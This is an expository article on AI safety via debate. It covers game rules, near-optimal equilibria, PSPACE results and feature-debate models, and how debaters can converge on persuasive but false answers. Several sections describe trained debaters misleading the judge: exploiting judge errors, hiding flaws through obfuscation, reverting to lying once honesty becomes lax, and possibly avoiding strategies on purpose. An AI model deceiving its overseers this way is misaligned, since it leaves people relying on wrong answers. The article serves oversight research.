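# Near-optimal play and equilibria in AI safety debate games

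## The debate game and the problem of near-optimal play

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot reliably check. Two AI systems answer a question and argue before a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, and training rewards the system the judge picks. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the method in *AI safety via debate* while working at OpenAI. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback to AI systems when their supervisors lack the time or skill to evaluate their work.

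The idea of debate comes from considering tasks of increasing difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks, and a system can learn those by imitation. They cannot demonstrate others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. On harder tasks, an answer may look fine but contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may also be wrong, and someone would then have to point that out. Repeating this process produces a debate.

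The argument for debate is based on what happens when both debaters play perfectly, but no trained system does. Whether the method works in practice therefore depends heavily on how debaters behave when their play is only close to perfect, and the theory of perfect play does not settle this.

### The rules

The 2018 game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
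3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) turn these rules into a mathematical model that separates the answering phase (step 2) from the argument phase (step 3). The split is useful because a debater's choice of answer depends on how it expects the argument to go.

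The judge also needs a stated rule for deciding who wins. The sample rule in the 2018 paper is "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Since human time is expensive, a model trained to predict human verdicts can judge most of the debates. The same neural network can play both sides, which keeps the debaters equal in strength. This matters because a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that its opponent cannot refute.

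Irving and colleagues argue that once training is over, users can stop after step 2 and read off the answer. The argument phase sets the debaters' incentives. A debater that has learned which answers survive an argument will open with one of them, even if no argument follows. In an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving described more intensive uses. The system could play a thousand debates from the same question to firm up its answer, or the user could judge a few of them to learn the reasons. A user who stops after step 2 sees only the answer, which will be wrong if both debaters have settled on a wrong one.

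The debate approach depends on what the 2018 paper calls its central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to support each lie with another, and the honest debater only has to refute one of them. In the interview, Irving illustrates this with a debate about whether quantum computers can solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A debater who misstates a definition loses as soon as the opponent points to Wikipedia. If a debater insists that quantum computers can solve all these problems, the opponent can ask for the algorithm, and the debater has to make one up. The opponent can then narrow the dispute to a piece of algebra that the judge can check.

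Irving and colleagues call the claim empirical, meaning it may hold for some judges and questions but not others. If it holds, they hope that in every equilibrium of the game both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

### One line of argument for a whole tree

The standard example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. At this point the judge would side with Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time, which makes Alaska look like the right answer. Bob responds that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Alice has nothing to add, so Bob wins.

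The verdict flipped with every statement, so it matters when the debate stops. In Irving and colleagues' game, it stops when one debater resigns because they no longer expect any further statement to change the judge's mind. It does not stop when the judge feels sure, since the judge could have felt sure after every statement and been wrong after some of them.

Alice and Bob never discussed most of what bears on the choice, such as the beaches, the temperatures in Alaska, or the possibility of Hawaii. All the possible points and counterpoints form a tree that is far too large to show anyone, and the debate followed a single path through it. That path is evidence about the rest of the tree because Alice picked it. She could have attacked Bali in any way, so if she is good at predicting which attacks will work, she chose her best one, and its failure suggests that the others would have failed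 too. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes one of those other paths, on which Alice also loses, arguably by more. She complains that Bali is too hot, Bob replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold, Alice says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob points out that it is January.

This is also why a debater may not change its answer midway. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii after hearing Bob's answer, she would have conceded that Bali beats Alaska, and she should lose. Switching would be sensible in an ordinary conversation, but in this game each side is presumed to have opened with its best answer.

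The compression gives debate its theoretical reach. With perfect play, a judge of modest computing power can settle questions in a class called PSPACE, far beyond what such a judge is thought able to solve alone. But the compression depends just as heavily on the debaters' skill. If Bob had never heard of expedited passport service, that one gap would be enough for the wrong answer, Alaska, to win, and the judge could not infer the rest of the tree from the path it saw.

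### Equilibrium, near-equilibrium and attractors

Some terms from game theory make "close to perfect" precise. A game is *zero-sum* if one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In debate, when the judge picks Alice as the winner, Bob loses as much as she wins. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Two honest debaters are in equilibrium if each would lose by lying, because the other would rebut the lie.

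The *value* of a zero-sum game is the first player's expected payoff when both players play optimally, and every Nash equilibrium gives this same value. If the rules are the same for both debaters, each has an even chance of winning under optimal play. An even split of wins is therefore no evidence that the answers are true, since two equally skilled liars would also split their wins evenly.

An *ε-equilibrium* relaxes the condition: neither player can gain more than ε by changing alone. Write $u_1(s_1, s_2)$ for Alice's chance of winning when she plays strategy $s_1$ and Bob plays $s_2$. The pair is an ε-equilibrium if

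$$u_1(s_1', s_2) \le u_1(s_1, s_2) + \varepsilon$$

for every alternative $s_1'$ open to Alice, and the same holds for Bob. If no change of strategy would raise either debater's win rate by more than one percentage point, they are in a 0.01-equilibrium. Near-optimal play means play of this kind with a small ε. The definition limits how much payoff a debater leaves on the table. It places no direct limit on how far what the debater says may stray from the truth.

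An *attractor* is a state to which learning or play returns after a small departure. This is a stronger property than being an equilibrium, since a marble balanced on a dome is at an equilibrium but rolls away when nudged. Irving and colleagues describe how honesty could fail to be an attractor. Both debaters learn to be honest and to expose lies, but once there are no lies left to expose, they lose that skill. Then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while. The danger doesn't show up in the payoffs, because two honest debaters who have lost the skill produce the same debates as two who still have it. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but the 2018 paper offers no guarantee that it will.

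### Three separate questions

Three questions about debate are easy to confuse: whether optimal play is honest, whether nearly optimal play is nearly honest, and whether training can find either kind of play. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

Some arithmetic shows how far honesty at the optimum can come apart from honesty near it. Suppose a debater gives wrong answers to a fraction $p$ of questions, and that replacing a wrong answer with the right one would raise its chance of winning that debate by δ. Correcting them all would raise its overall win rate by $p\delta$. In an ε-equilibrium that gain cannot exceed ε, so

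$$p \le \varepsilon / \delta.$$

If ε is 0.01 and a wrong answer turns an even contest into a certain loss, δ is 0.5, and the debater can be wrong on at most 2% of questions. If the judge is so easily fooled that a wrong answer lowers the debater's chance of winning by only one percentage point, δ is 0.01 and the bound is 100%, so the debater may be wrong every time. Perfectly optimal play would still be perfectly honest before this judge, since every wrong answer lowers the chance of winning, but how honest near-optimal play must be depends on how much a wrong answer lowers it.

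In a short section on the neighbourhood of equilibrium, the 2018 paper concedes that no practical system can play optimally, so approximately optimal play is what matters. It expresses the hope that debaters near the optimum will still try to be honest and convincing, sometimes missing arguments but not intentionally misleading the judge, though it admits that this is "far from a solid argument." It adds that behaviour near equilibrium depends critically on the judge and the instructions, in particular on how much the judge values hearing a better argument relative to having flaws pointed out. The arithmetic above suggests a reason for this, since the judge's rule largely determines δ.

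*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* repeats the hope that misleading the judge will be a losing strategy, provided the two sides are reasonably well matched, though it accepts that debaters who are bad at predicting which arguments will win give worse answers. This is plausible where a lie is easy to expose. Irving described a harder case in the Future of Life Institute interview. One debater claims that there are no black swans, when exactly one exists and the opponent is too weak to find it. The false claim wins, even though the debaters may be perfectly matched and neither need intend any deception. A missed argument can therefore leave the person relying on the answer as misinformed as a deliberate lie would.

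Debaters near optimal play may even try to mislead again. Irving and colleagues note that a Go player who is behind will start a large fight, since a gamble that lowers their expected score may still raise their chance of winning. A losing debater has the same reason to gamble. It might look for a subtle argument that could turn out to matter, which would be useful, or it might try a misleading one.

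Later theoretical work has tried to turn this hope into a theorem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, work with an approximate equilibrium in which one debater commits to a strategy, the other replies to it, and neither can gain more than a small amount α by deviating. They count a set of rules as successful if the answering debater is right on almost all questions in every such equilibrium. This standard is an average, so it allows errors on particular questions. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, tighten it for the same class of problems with rules that make honesty a dominant strategy on each individual question, meaning the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Both results require conditions on how the debaters break a problem into parts, and neither shows that training will produce the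 strategies they describe.

The choice of game helps somewhat with that last point. Two-player zero-sum games are much easier to solve than games with more players or partly shared interests, at least when the game is small enough to write out as a table, and self-play has produced superhuman Go programs. A debate in natural language is far too large to write out this way. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) treat "training has reached an approximate global equilibrium" and "the system is mostly correct in such equilibria" as two claims that need separate evidence. They also distinguish global equilibria from local ones, in which no small change would help either debater. When further training stops yielding gains, that is evidence of a local equilibrium. A very different strategy might still do better, and the debaters may never have tried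 it, possibly on purpose. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues say they do not yet know how to rule this out, and call it a major gap.

Training might also settle on a bad strategy such as obfuscation, in which a debater hides a flaw in an argument so complicated that neither side can feasibly find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call obfuscation a "likely attractor state" in some settings because it emerged unprompted in earlier experiments.

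### Why strong debaters should agree

In a courtroom or a debating contest, somebody has to argue each side. Here nobody does. The debaters choose what to argue for, and both may argue for the same thing. (The 2018 paper's own image experiments did assign one debater to lie, to test whether honesty wins, so a shared answer could not arise in them.)

If telling the truth wins, contradicting a true answer loses, so two strong debaters will both give the true answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* concludes that if judges may declare ties, ties will be common with strong play. Kovařík and Carey's model shows why. Let $v(a, b)$ be the expected payoff to a debater answering $a$ against one answering $b$, given the best possible arguments on both sides. The speaking order is drawn at random, which makes the game symmetric, so $v(a, b) = -v(b, a)$ and two identical answers earn zero. Suppose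 that one answer beats every other. A debater who gives it never expects less than zero, and a debater who gives any other answer loses to it, so in the only equilibrium both debaters give that answer.

The debaters converge on whichever answer is easiest to defend before this judge, whether or not it is true, and Kovařík and Carey construct a case where it is wrong. Their question is whether an odd number of facts on a list are true. Each debater can reveal only some of the facts. The judge initially considers each fact equally likely to be true or false, and rewards answers close to the judge's own final belief. If neither debater can reveal the whole list alone, either one can keep the judge's probability of "yes" at exactly one half by leaving a fact unrevealed. So both debaters answer "one half", although the true answer is yes or no, and neither can gain by changing its answer.

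## What perfectly played debates look like in mathematical models

Human judges are too complicated to describe in a theorem, so mathematical models of debate replace them with something simpler. In the 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues use a computer program that reads the debate and outputs true or false. The program never makes a mistake and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The debaters have unlimited computing power. These assumptions make it possible to work out exactly what perfect play achieves.

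### Why longer debates settle harder questions

With no debaters, the judge runs the program $H$ on the question $q$, and the problems it can solve this way make up the class P. If one debater, Alice, can make a single statement $x$, the answer is yes if there is an $x$ that $H$ accepts. For example, the judge may be unable to find a solution to a huge sudoku, but it can check a completed grid that Alice supplies. Problems whose yes answers are easy to check in this way make up the class NP.

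An opponent extends the judge's reach further. Alice makes a statement $x$, Bob replies with $y$, and Alice wins if there is an $x$ such that $H$ accepts for all $y$. Some chess puzzles have this form: is there a move for White after which every reply by Black allows checkmate? Longer debates keep alternating:

$$\exists x_0\ \forall x_1\ \exists x_2\ \cdots\ H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1$$

The formula is true exactly when Alice can force a win. This means she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, with the judge siding with her at the end.

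The 2018 theorem is that optimal debate can decide every problem in PSPACE if the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof takes two lines, because textbooks already show that every PSPACE problem has a formula of this shape. The judge runs the $H$ in that formula, and whichever side is right has a winning strategy. Li and colleagues trace the idea, all-powerful provers trying to convince a polynomial-time checker, to work on "alternating Turing machines" from 1981. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), adding cross-examination expands the class further, to NEXP.

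PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a cap on the number of turns, and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps, as long as a description of its state stays small. Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies and do not expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They argue that the judge need not be what limits the system. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, doubt that computing power is the right thing to model. They expect AI systems to outdo people mostly by having learned facts about the world that people haven't, as they suggest the protein-folding system AlphaFold did, so the judge would mainly lack facts rather than time to compute.

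### Counting the primes up to 16

Irving and colleagues use counting primes as an example of a debate on a PSPACE problem. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must split her total between the two halves of the range. Bob then picks the half whose count he thinks is false, and she must split that count in turn.

| Split | Alice's claims | True counts | Bob picks |
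|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 3 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 4 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | neither is | 15 |

After four splits, the judge has to check whether 15 is prime. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. Hiding the extra prime elsewhere would not have helped. Her two numbers at each split have to add up to a false total, so at least one is false, and Bob can pick that one. If she had claimed six and split truthfully, Bob would have had no false claim to challenge, so her best opening is the right answer.

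Doubling the range adds only one split. A debate about the primes up to $2^{100}$, roughly a 1 followed by 30 zeros, takes a hundred splits, and the judge only has to check some additions and test one number.

To be sure of winning, Bob has to choose correctly at every split. If he once picks a half where Alice's count is true, she can tell the truth from then on and win. Suppose she keeps her lie in one half at each split and Bob finds that half 99% of the time. He then catches her in about 96% of debates with four splits, but in only 37% of debates with a hundred. A small error rate per move can therefore add up to a large ε. With a hundred splits, Bob is far from optimal in the sense of an ε-equilibrium, because perfect play would raise his chance of winning by 63 percentage points.

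The same halving works for a deterministic simulation. Alice states the result after all the steps and after half of them, Bob says which half contains the error, and they continue until only a single step is in dispute. This fails if the process is random, because Alice could choose the noise herself so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues know of no natural way to debate such simulations.

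*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the judge's own work. Alice writes out every step of the computation that the judge would have done, Bob points to a step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation has $m$ steps, the judge reads $\log_2 m$ bits to locate the step and three more to check it. The paper gives a total of about 20 bits for an input of a million bits. That seems to be the minimum rather than the typical number, since $\log_2$ of a million is about 20 and the paper proves that no question that depends on the whole input can be judged with fewer. A computation with a trillion steps would take about 43. Both numbers are tiny, but the debaters again need unlimited computing power, and Alice would have to write out all trillion steps.

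### How optimal debaters argue

The prime debate has the features that Irving and colleagues expect of optimal play in general. It follows a single line of argument, passing through only five of the 31 ranges that repeated halving of the numbers up to 16 produces, counting the full range and the single numbers. Bob disputes only the claim that decides the verdict. He never mentions the range from 1 to 8, because he and Alice agree about it.

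Competitive debaters lose points for leaving an opponent's argument unanswered, but in the AI debate game a debater can win by exposing a single flaw, even if the opponent made several other arguments. Irving and colleagues worry that people will find this rule unnatural. If Bob makes one moving point and one weak point, and Alice shows that the weak one was misleading, the judge may still want to side with Bob because of the moving one. But doing so would undermine the game, because a debater could then win by making more arguments than the opponent can answer.

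The ban on changing position matters here too. If Alice could take back her claim that there are three primes from 9 to 16, Bob's challenge would prove nothing, because she could move the lie to the other half. Once the dispute has narrowed to whether 15 is prime, she will lose whether she resigns or waits for the judge to do the division.

Irving and colleagues imagine this on a harder subject. Alice says that a proof thousands of pages long is wrong and that the first mistake is a certain lemma on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge doesn't know the terms used in any of these statements. The debaters keep narrowing the dispute until they reach an inference the judge can check by its form alone, such as "every forgetful functor is unique, so this one is." Alice can't escape by continually rejecting earlier statements, because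 she has already said where the *first* mistake is. Even a judge who can hold only three statements in mind at a time could in theory follow such a debate, just as an amateur can check that each move in a Go game is legal and then count the score.

Whether people can judge like this is an empirical question. Arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence fit the format badly, because the conclusion can be likely even if any one piece is wrong, so refuting one shouldn't settle the debate. Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They also suggest testing whether a debate has worked by asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. If the opinion is still swinging at the end, the debate was too short or the format has failed.

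### Admitting ignorance

Some questions are too hard for the debaters or would take too long to argue. If the rules require a definite answer anyway, the judge can't distinguish it from any other answer. Irving and colleagues therefore want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance, but only if the debater successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Otherwise, debaters could safely claim ignorance on every question.

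In the vacation debate, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob would then have to find an advantage of Bali that the judge doesn't regard as merely incomparable with some advantage of Alaska.

A game gives a sharper version. Suppose the question is who wins from a given position, and the debate can last only 100 moves. Alice says that 100 moves won't settle it. The two then play from that position, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, Alice was wrong to plead ignorance. If she is still in the game, she has justified her plea. (She may also just have met a weak Bob, so this too relies on strong play.)

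The existence of long lines of play isn't enough to justify a plea of ignorance. Professional Go games rarely last more than 400 moves. Games of more than $10^{47}$ moves are possible, but nobody thinks this makes Go positions impossible to judge. Irving and colleagues use two small game trees to show when the plea should succeed. One player wants a high final score and the other a low one. The question is whether perfect play gives a score of 4 or less, and the debate allows two moves, although some lines run to three. In the first tree, the low player can reach a 4 or a 2 within two moves, so the longer lines are irrelevant and a plea of ignorance should lose. In the second, the high player can steer towards a three-move line, which the low player can avoid only by accepting a 10. Perfect play there gives a score of 5, but a two-move debate can't reach the end of the line to show this,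 so the debater who pleads ignorance should win.

Judges have to balance the risk that debaters plead ignorance too often against the risk that they do it too rarely. Pleading ignorance too often makes debate useless, which everyone can see. But if Alice gives a confident answer when she should have pleaded ignorance, and Bob can't refute it, there may be no sign of a problem.

### The most persuasive answer

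In the PSPACE model, the judge can always reach a claim it can check. Kovařík and Carey study a wider range of debates, including some where the truth is hard to defend. Debaters in their model know how the argument phase would turn out for every pair of answers, so they open with the most persuasive answer.

So the quality of a debate design depends on how accurate its most persuasive answer is. Kovařík and Carey define the *debate error* as the distance between the truth and the debate's answer, by default in the worst case over all possible states of the world and all optimal strategies. The debaters in their model play perfectly, so any error comes from the design of the debate and is unrelated to the ε of near-optimal play.

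To get concrete results, they study a stripped-down version that they call *feature debate*. The world is a list of facts, or features, and the question asks for some quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on them. The debaters know all the facts. They take turns revealing them, one at a time, until each has revealed $N$. They can't lie about a fact, because the judge could check it. The judge starts with accurate probabilities, updates them correctly on each fact, and pays each debater according to whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate $\hat f$:

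$$u_1 = |\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two answers and $u_1$ is the first debater's payoff. *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* describes a similar, older economic model in which two fully informed debaters with opposed interests present hard evidence to a listener who has to decide.

If the answer depends on at most $N$ facts, optimal play is truthful. Either debater can reveal every relevant fact alone, so neither can prevent the judge from learning the true answer, and a debater can safely defend only that answer.

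If the answer depends on more facts than a debater can reveal, optimal play can be badly wrong. Suppose the question is whether ten switches are all on, and each debater can reveal only three facts. All ten are on, but the judge starts out thinking that each is equally likely to be on or off. The debater arguing for yes reveals three switches that are on, and the opponent talks about something else. The judge then puts the chance that the seven unseen switches are all on at 1 in 128. Both debaters can predict this, so both answer 1/128, when the truth is 1. Kovařík and Carey get the largest possible error with just one more fact than a debater can reveal, by making each condition so unlikely in advance that the judge gives the unseen one no chance.

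This is worse than the example from the previous section, where the debaters answer "one half" to a question about whether the number of true facts is odd. That answer is wrong, but it fairly reflects how little a short debate can show, and a judge could treat it as an admission of ignorance. The answer 1/128 sounds confident, yet neither debater has told the judge anything false.

Both failures occur because the debaters can only reveal single facts, a restriction that ordinary debates don't have. If Alice could say "all ten switches are on," Bob would have to name one that was off, and the judge would check it. The debaters could settle the odd-or-even question by repeated halving, as in the primes example, and ten splits would narrow a dispute over a thousand facts to one of them. Kovařík and Carey think that high-level claims, which commit a debater to something the opponent can attack,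 are critical to whether debate works, though they leave modelling them to later work. Their bad cases are best read as a warning about debates that consist only of evidence, without such claims.

Feature debate captures some problems that richer debates may share, such as stalling. Bob can reveal a fact that would ruin Alice's case unless a second fact also holds. Both facts are so unlikely that the judge had ignored them. The judge's estimate drops to zero, and Alice has to use a turn to reveal the second fact. If the repair takes $k$ facts, Alice needs $k$ turns to answer one statement by Bob.

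Another problem is a judge who keeps changing sides. In the odd-or-even question, suppose the judge expects almost every fact to be false. Each time a debater reveals a true one, the judge switches confidently between "even" and "odd", so the last speaker wins. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for this by reversing the speaking order. If that changes the payoffs much, the debate is probably far from the truth. But a debate can pass this test and still reach the wrong answer, as in the switches example, where the order makes no difference.

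Debates do better when each fact is independent evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a car. Each fact then multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, and each debater reveals the strongest evidence first. Suppose the odds of "yes" start even. Four facts favour "yes" and multiply the odds by 8, 2, 2 and 2, while two facts favour "no" and divide the odds by 4 each. All the evidence together gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. With two turns each, the revealed evidence cancels out and the judge ends at 50%. With four turns each, the "no" side runs out of evidence and the judge reaches 80%. The error depends on how much one side's unrevealed evidence outweighs the other's, so a short debate can mislead even here, but not by much if most of the weight is in a few strong facts.

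More debate doesn't always help. In the economic model in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), a judge listens to an expert and a quack who each report a number between −1 and 1. In one equilibrium, the expert reports the truth, the quack picks a number at random, and the judge does as well as any set of rules allows, so a longer exchange can't improve the result. Bare numbers give the debaters little to argue over, whereas in the PSPACE debates each extra statement narrows the dispute towards something the judge can check.

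### When persuasion and truth come apart

All of these judges reason correctly from what they hear, which people often fail to do. For a claim as complicated as "this AI system is safe to deploy," a strong enough debater might convince a person of either side. Debaters trained to win would learn to exploit any difference between what persuades the judge and what is true, and would exploit it more as they improved. The truth may also take longer to explain. A false claim can be short and appealing while the correction needs a textbook's worth of background, any part of which the opponent can also attack.

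In the prime debate, suppose the judge is right about every number up to 16 except 15, which the judge thinks is prime. Alice now wins by claiming seven primes. If she claims six, the correct total, Bob leads the debate to 15 and the judge rules against her. The judge is wrong about only one number in sixteen, but optimal play gives the wrong total every time because both debaters know where the mistake is and can exploit it. A single mistake anywhere in a range of $2^{100}$ numbers would have the same effect, and better debaters would find it more reliably.

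The theorem doesn't cover judges who make mistakes, since it assumes a judge who makes none. Perfect play gives whatever answer follows from the judge's verdicts. In their safety case, Buhl and colleagues describe an imaginary process that would examine every argument and counterargument. This would be far too much work to carry out, so they want debate to reproduce the results with much less work. They treat whether the process would reach the truth with a human judge as a separate question.

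Irving and colleagues accept that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a debater who opens with a popular falsehood may be impossible to beat. They argue that above some threshold of judging ability, only the strength of the debaters should limit debate, but they don't know whether people are above it. They suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, finding people who judge better than others, or identifying the questions that people can't judge. Voting helps with random mistakes but not with mistakes that most people make, which are the kind that optimal debaters would look for.

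Later work treats such shared mistakes as an open problem. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists systematic human error among the major problems for debate, and asks whether one debater could be allowed to block questions that exploit a known human bias. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks for assumptions about human error that are reasonable in advance and that experiments can verify. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could verify the error rate when many of the questions put to the judge have no known right answer. This objection is hard to answer, because experimenters can measure judges' errors on questions with known answers, but debate is meant for questions without them.

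Even with a perfect judge, the debaters have to learn what the judge will accept, which the classical models leave out. Lechner and colleagues give a small example of what can go wrong. The answer to a question is yes or no, and the first debater can support an answer with one of two arguments. The strong argument makes the judge rule correctly whatever the opponent replies, but with the weak one, the verdict depends on the reply. Neither debater knows at first which is which. A quarter of the time, the first debater starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument, the opponent's reply leads the judge to accept that answer, and the first debater never has a reason to change it.

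The opponent could start winning by changing its reply, so the pair are not in a Nash equilibrium. But by the usual standard of keeping worst-case losses low, its current reply is as good as any other, because every reply loses to the unbeatable argument. Lechner and colleagues therefore count only the losses that the opponent could have avoided. The expected number of wrong answers is then at most 1.5, however long training lasts.

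They also find that learning from debate is unusually sensitive to wrong verdicts. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees an answer after each guess, its error rate can eventually fall to about the rate at which those answers are wrong. In debate, the learner sees only verdicts. Lechner and colleagues construct problems where the best deterministic learner makes $d$ mistakes with a flawless judge, but where $k$ wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to $kd$. This holds even when the two debaters cooperate to find the truth.

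## Mathematical models of debaters who give the same answer

Two debaters who know which answer is most persuasive will both give it. Debaters who play only nearly optimally may both give the same slightly less persuasive answer. Whether they keep giving it depends on how much either would gain by switching alone to a more persuasive one.

### When a shared answer is an equilibrium

Let $V(b,a)$ be the chance that a debater who answers $b$ beats one who answers $a$, when both argue as well as possible. If the rules treat the debaters alike, $V(a,b) = 1 - V(b,a)$, and two identical answers each win half the time. So if Bob answers $a$, Alice can get 1/2 by answering $a$ too, and $b$ is better for her only if $V(b,a)$ is above 1/2. The shared answer $a$ is therefore an equilibrium exactly when

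$$V(b,a) \le \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every answer } b,$$

and it is an ε-equilibrium when no $V(b,a)$ exceeds 1/2 + ε.

Speaking first or second can be an advantage, so treating the debaters alike takes some care. The designers could draw the order at random or have both debaters make their statements at the same time. Irving and colleagues also suggest playing two debates, with the order reversed in the second, or giving one side a head start, as in Go, where the second player gets 6.5 extra points.

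The condition doesn't depend on which answer is true, so a wrong shared answer is an exact equilibrium if nobody can bring the judge to favour another answer over it. This can happen because the judge firmly holds a false belief, like the judge who thought that 15 was prime, or because the debate is too short to show what is wrong, as with the ten switches.

Once both debaters have given the same wrong answer, the argument phase can do little to correct it. In feature debate, they each score zero whatever they reveal. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, the judge still names a winner, in the hope that the debaters will compete to explain the answer well and to find details that the other missed. But if Alice notices halfway through that the answer is wrong, she has little to gain from saying so, because she gave it too and the rules forbid her to change it. She might gain something if the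 judge punishes misleading statements even when this leaves the question unanswered, which Irving and colleagues also suggest. The correction mostly has to come from the answering phase of a later debate, when a debater expects a different answer to win.

### Why agreement has no pull of its own

Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are both shared equilibria. Because $a$ is one, $V(b,a)$ is at most 1/2. Because $b$ is one, $V(a,b)$ is at most 1/2, so $V(b,a)$ is at least 1/2. Therefore $V(b,a)$ is exactly 1/2, and a debater can swap one answer for the other without doing worse.

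This is a case of the general fact that equilibrium strategies in two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable. It follows because all equilibria of such a game have the same value, which Kovařík and Carey also rely on. Alice's strategy from any equilibrium guarantees her at least the value of the game, whatever Bob does, and Bob's strategy from any equilibrium holds her to at most that value. If they take their strategies from two different equilibria, she therefore gets exactly the value, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

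An equilibrium is *strict* if a player who moves away from it alone always does worse. Two shared answers can't both be strict equilibria, since a player who switches alone from one to the other does no worse. If one shared answer is a strict equilibrium, the game has no other equilibrium.

Drivers choosing a side of the road all want to match, so everyone driving on the left is a strict equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. Debaters in a zero-sum game have no such common interest. If matching Bob's answer helps Alice, it hurts Bob by the same amount. She has a reason to repeat his answer only if no other answer would do better against it.

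Feature debate is an example of a game with several shared equilibria. Kovařík and Carey prove that its optimal answers fill an interval. The lower end is the judge's final estimate when the debater arguing for a low number speaks last, and the upper end is the estimate when the debater arguing for a high number does. Suppose the ends are 0.3 and 0.7, and Alice answers 0.4 while Bob answers 0.6. Alice pulls the judge down to 0.3 when she speaks last, Bob pulls the judge up to 0.7 when he does, and each wins by 0.2. Since the speaking order is random, they tie on average. They would also tie if both answered 0.4 or both answered 0.6, so neither has an incentive to move towards the other's answer or towards the truth. The interval can cover almost every possible answer, as it does in the odd-or-even question where each new fact flips the judge's opinion.

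A game can also have no shared equilibrium. Chung and Duggan (2019), in *A Formal Theory of Democratic Deliberation*, give an example about which car to buy, where three criteria rank three cars in a circle:

| Rank | Fuel economy | Cost | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Luxury sedan | Minivan | Sports car |
| Middle | Minivan | Sports car | Luxury sedan |
| Worst | Sports car | Luxury sedan | Minivan |

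Suppose the judge favours whichever car is better on two of the three criteria. The sedan then beats the minivan, the minivan beats the sports car, and the sports car beats the sedan. Whichever car the debaters agree on, one of them can win by switching. The only equilibrium is for each debater to pick a car at random, so they agree by chance in a third of their debates.

### An estimate that is off by four

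An illustration with invented numbers shows how strongly a debate can pull near-optimal debaters off a wrong answer. The question asks for a number, the true answer is 100, and the judge tends to favour the closer answer:

$$V(b,a) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-k\,(|a-100| - |b-100|)\big)}, \qquad k = 0.05.$$

If both debaters say 104, each wins half the time. If Alice switches to 100, her answer is closer by 4, the exponential is $e^{-0.2}$, and she wins 55% of the time. No other answer would do better. Her gain is 0.05, so both saying 104 is an ε-equilibrium at ε = 0.05, but not an exact equilibrium.

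Debaters in this model have an incentive to give the true answer rather than to match each other. If the true answer is 100, Alice's best reply is 100 whatever Bob says. If she says 104 and he says 96, they are equally far off and win equally often, so she would gain nothing by switching to his answer.

A smaller ε brings the debaters closer to 100. For this judge, the largest error that two debaters can share is about $4\varepsilon/k$, or 80ε, which is 4 at ε = 0.05 and 0.8 at ε = 0.01. A less discerning judge has a smaller $k$. With $k$ = 0.005, both debaters could be off by 40 and still be within 0.05 of optimal.

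The results also depend on the shape of the judge's response. Suppose the judge responds to the difference in *squared* errors, multiplied by 0.0125 so that a debater who moves from 104 to 100 still wins 55% of the time. The table shows the gain, in percentage points, for a debater who moves while the other does not.

| Move | Judge responds to error | Judge responds to squared error |
|---|---|---|
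| 104 to 100 | 4.98 | 4.98 |
| 104 to 103 | 1.25 | 2.19 |
| 102 to 101 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 101 to 100 | 1.25 | 0.31 |

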